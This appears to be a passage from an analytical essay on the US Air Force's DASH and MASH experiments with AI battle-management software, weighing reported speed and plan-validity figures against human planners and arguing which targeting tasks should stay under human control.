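In DASH 2, the software read battlefield data and gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. The assessors measured the speed, quantity and quality of the recommendations. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

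Estimates of the speed-up range from 16 to 400 times, and even the lowest would greatly change the job. Ohlund put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same Air Force team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software about 120 times faster per set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and put the speed-up at 400 times.

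Quality is the more important question for a weapon. Claude said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that its mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. The algorithm in this example lacks a relevant fact, which a programmer can add, and Claude expected later versions to include such factors.

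The number of options is a further difficulty. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and nobody can check 300 options in a few minutes, so the operator depends on the ranking. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. A list of 300 would contain 90 bad options at 70%, and still 30 at 90%. The published results don't include how often the top-ranked option was valid, which would be the useful figure.

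But people also lack relevant facts. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, which many of the Air Force participants knew little about. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft when a space system might do the job without endangering a crew. If people alone had searched for options, they would have missed good ones, so the case for listing tasks to keep human has to account for information that only the computer has.

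### Software that plans better than people

The strongest evidence against keeping planning human comes from DASH 3. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best software's options were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, about twice the human rate. The organisers watched for hallucinations (information an AI system makes up) and saw none.

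The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the other tools' scores are not public. The accounts also omit the number of operators and the exact criteria for a valid plan. Ohlund described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages to read beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered details. They were also using unclassified approximations of their usual data.

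The winning company's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. This was skilled human work, and a mistake in it could affect every plan that followed. When software takes over planning, someone still has to decide what information to give it, and that task belongs on one of the designer's lists.

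The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed. The 97% result therefore doesn't show whether the software still made the kind of mistake that Claude described after DASH 2.

These are good reasons not to treat 97% and 48% as general rates, but they don't support the old assumption that only people can plan. The developers had very little time, and later tools will probably be better. In research on ground combat, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) also concludes that software can support decisions during a battle, though it leaves open how the decision-maker and the system should interact. A designer who put "writing courses of action" on the list of human tasks because machines couldn't do it should now take it off.

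Choosing between the plans is a separate task. A plan is viable if the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapon suits the target and the support arrives on time. These requirements resemble the rules that removed unsuitable Tomahawks, but a whole plan has far more of them. Two plans can both meet the requirements even if one uses up the last interceptors and the other risks a tanker crew, and the viability score doesn't show which is better.

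Software can also rank plans, and in DASH 2 it ranked them according to the commander's stated intent. This may work well when the intent covers the situation, but someone still has to state the intent and notice when events have made it outdated.

DASH 3 also tested complexity more than uncertainty. Cummings expected tasks that depend on expertise under high uncertainty to be especially hard to automate, according to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018). The DASH 3 problems were difficult, but the briefing pack gave the performance of the missiles and jammers, including their chances of success against particular targets. A computer has a large advantage when the relevant facts are in 20 pages and people can't remember them all. That advantage may be smaller when facts are missing or an enemy has planted false ones.

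In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, the Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025) warns more generally against relying too much on numerical measures. He recalls the "body count" that the US defence secretary Robert McNamara used to track progress in Vietnam. The comparison is a little unfair to DASH, since a plan that can't work is useless whatever its other merits. But the Air Force could count valid plans more easily than wise ones, and developers will improve whatever it counts.

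The published results also don't show whether the operators caught bad plans. One participant said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. That is encouraging if she could recognise where they fell short. Researchers could test this by inserting a known number of faulty plans and counting how many the operators approved. They could also compare people alone, software alone and the two together to see whether human review improved the result.

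### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force connected software for all three functions in a follow-up called MASH. Tools from different companies exchanged results through a program the Air Force Research Laboratory had written. Space Force operators took part for the first time.

Linking the steps makes hidden knowledge a bigger problem. If the first tool wrongly rules out an action, the second never searches for a weapon to carry it out, and the third never generates a plan for it. An operator who sees only the finished plans may have no sign that anything is missing.

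Errors can also accumulate. Suppose each tool is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. Three tools in a row would all be right 0.97³, or 91%, of the time. For all 13 battle management functions, the figure would be 0.97¹³, or 67%. The real success rate could be higher if later tools catch earlier mistakes, or if an error doesn't affect the final plan. Even so, a designer should choose some points in the sequence where a person can see and correct an intermediate result.

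Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis of the MASH results was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. An Air Force captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and could now complete five or six in that time.

A further DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley's U.S. Air Force report, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Ohlund is quoted there as saying that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems test human judgement better than scenarios in which all the facts are supplied. However, the report gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the software kept its advantage.

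### When people are worse at the tasks they keep

Cummings has argued forcefully that keeping a person in charge of a task could lead to deaths if a machine is better at it. Cummings's 2019 essay in Technology and Society describes two disasters in which people made the important decisions. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had led planners to the wrong building. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know.

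Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, concludes that if autonomous targeting ever proves better than people in changing situations, armed forces will be obliged to use it. This is compatible with the earlier advice about Tomahawks. If a designer kept a task human because the machine was unreliable, that reason no longer holds once the machine has become clearly more reliable in realistic conditions, and the task should go to the machine.

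The two disasters also show that keeping a task human isn't enough. The planners in 1999 chose the target themselves, but they had the wrong location. A computer with the same maps would have made the same mistake. In 1994 the pilots needed information that someone on the radar aircraft already had. Automatically sharing the clearance with everyone concerned could have helped them more than changing who decided to fire. The list of tasks to keep human should therefore include what information the person needs for each task and how they will get it.

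Sometimes a human check does more harm than good. If software writes 1,000 plans, 30 of them faulty, a reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty plans but also rejects 10% of the sound ones will stop 18 faulty plans and block 97 sound ones. The check is clearly worthwhile if each faulty plan would have hit a hospital and each rejection causes only a few minutes' delay. But if the plans are responses to incoming missiles, blocking 97 sound ones could be much worse than letting the 18 faulty ones through.

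Moral and legal reasons for keeping a task human still apply when a machine performs it better. A government may accept some loss of performance so that a person remains answerable for killing, just as a court may prefer a jury to a program that predicts verdicts more consistently. But the government should know how large the loss is. If it labels a task "human" without measuring how well people do it, the loss is hidden from those who have to accept it.

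### When the enemy leaves no time

People can't keep a task they have no time to do. Cummings notes in an essay for Technology and Society that even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and respond, and that people often can't react in time to incoming rockets.

The reply, as in Devitt's proposal for meaningful human command, is to move the human decision earlier. Cummings argues that people exercise the most meaningful control over offensive weapons when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions, and proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and testing establishes that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a person could. By this standard, Cummings considers a Tomahawk acceptable against a fixed, well-mapped building. Emergent targets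 are much harder, because no weapon relying on machine learning had met the standard for them when Cummings wrote.

In the essay, printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Cummings calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept". That goes too far for slower decisions, such as choosing which Tomahawk to redirect, but is fairer when an operator has three seconds to approve a shot. Cummings acknowledges that certification has a weakness too, since engineers did not know how to predict when such systems would fail in unforeseen conditions.

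An armed force can add to the time pressure from the enemy if it uses faster software to give people more to do instead of longer to think. In the MASH captain's example, the team completed five or six assignments in 50 minutes to an hour, or about ten minutes each, compared with nearly an hour before. It used the time saved to complete more assignments rather than to consider each one for longer. That may be the right choice in a large battle. If commanders want people to make careful judgements, the list of tasks kept for people should set a minimum time for each judgement, and the workload should allow for it.

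### Both lists, but not always equal

The argument establishes that a designer needs both lists. "Equally important" is a stronger claim, and it depends on what the designer is comparing.

If a list's importance means the harm from getting it wrong, which list matters more varies from one weapon to another. With Patriot, too much automation was the greater danger when friendly aircraft were nearby, but too little would be the greater danger in a mass missile attack. The figures reported for planning in DASH 3 suggest that leaving all the work to people would have produced many unworkable plans.

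The tasks to keep human need their own list, because people and machines share many tasks. A list of tasks to automate would also settle which ones stay human only if every task went wholly to one side. Making the human list by subtraction would also bring back the problem of leftover tasks.

Cummings and Guerlain suggest that knowing where not to automate may be even more important than knowing where to automate. This is most useful as advice about where to spend effort. Companies have an obvious interest in finding tasks for their software. Seven teams built tools in DASH 2 and DASH 3, and the public accounts describe no team assigned to find decisions that should stay with people. When finding tasks to automate gets this much more attention, another week of work will probably do more good if it is spent identifying tasks to keep human. The same reasoning would favour automation in an organisation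 that clung to manual methods while its crews fell behind.

The Air Force could begin with "perceive actionable entity", the function it tested first. According to Henley's account of DASH 1, this function determines which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable". A computer can work out what is possible from the range, fuel and position of each unit. It can check what is permissible against written rules and pass unclear cases to someone with the authority to decide them. What is desirable depends on which losses the commander is prepared to accept, so the software could show the likely consequences of each action and leave the desirability part of its recommendation blank.
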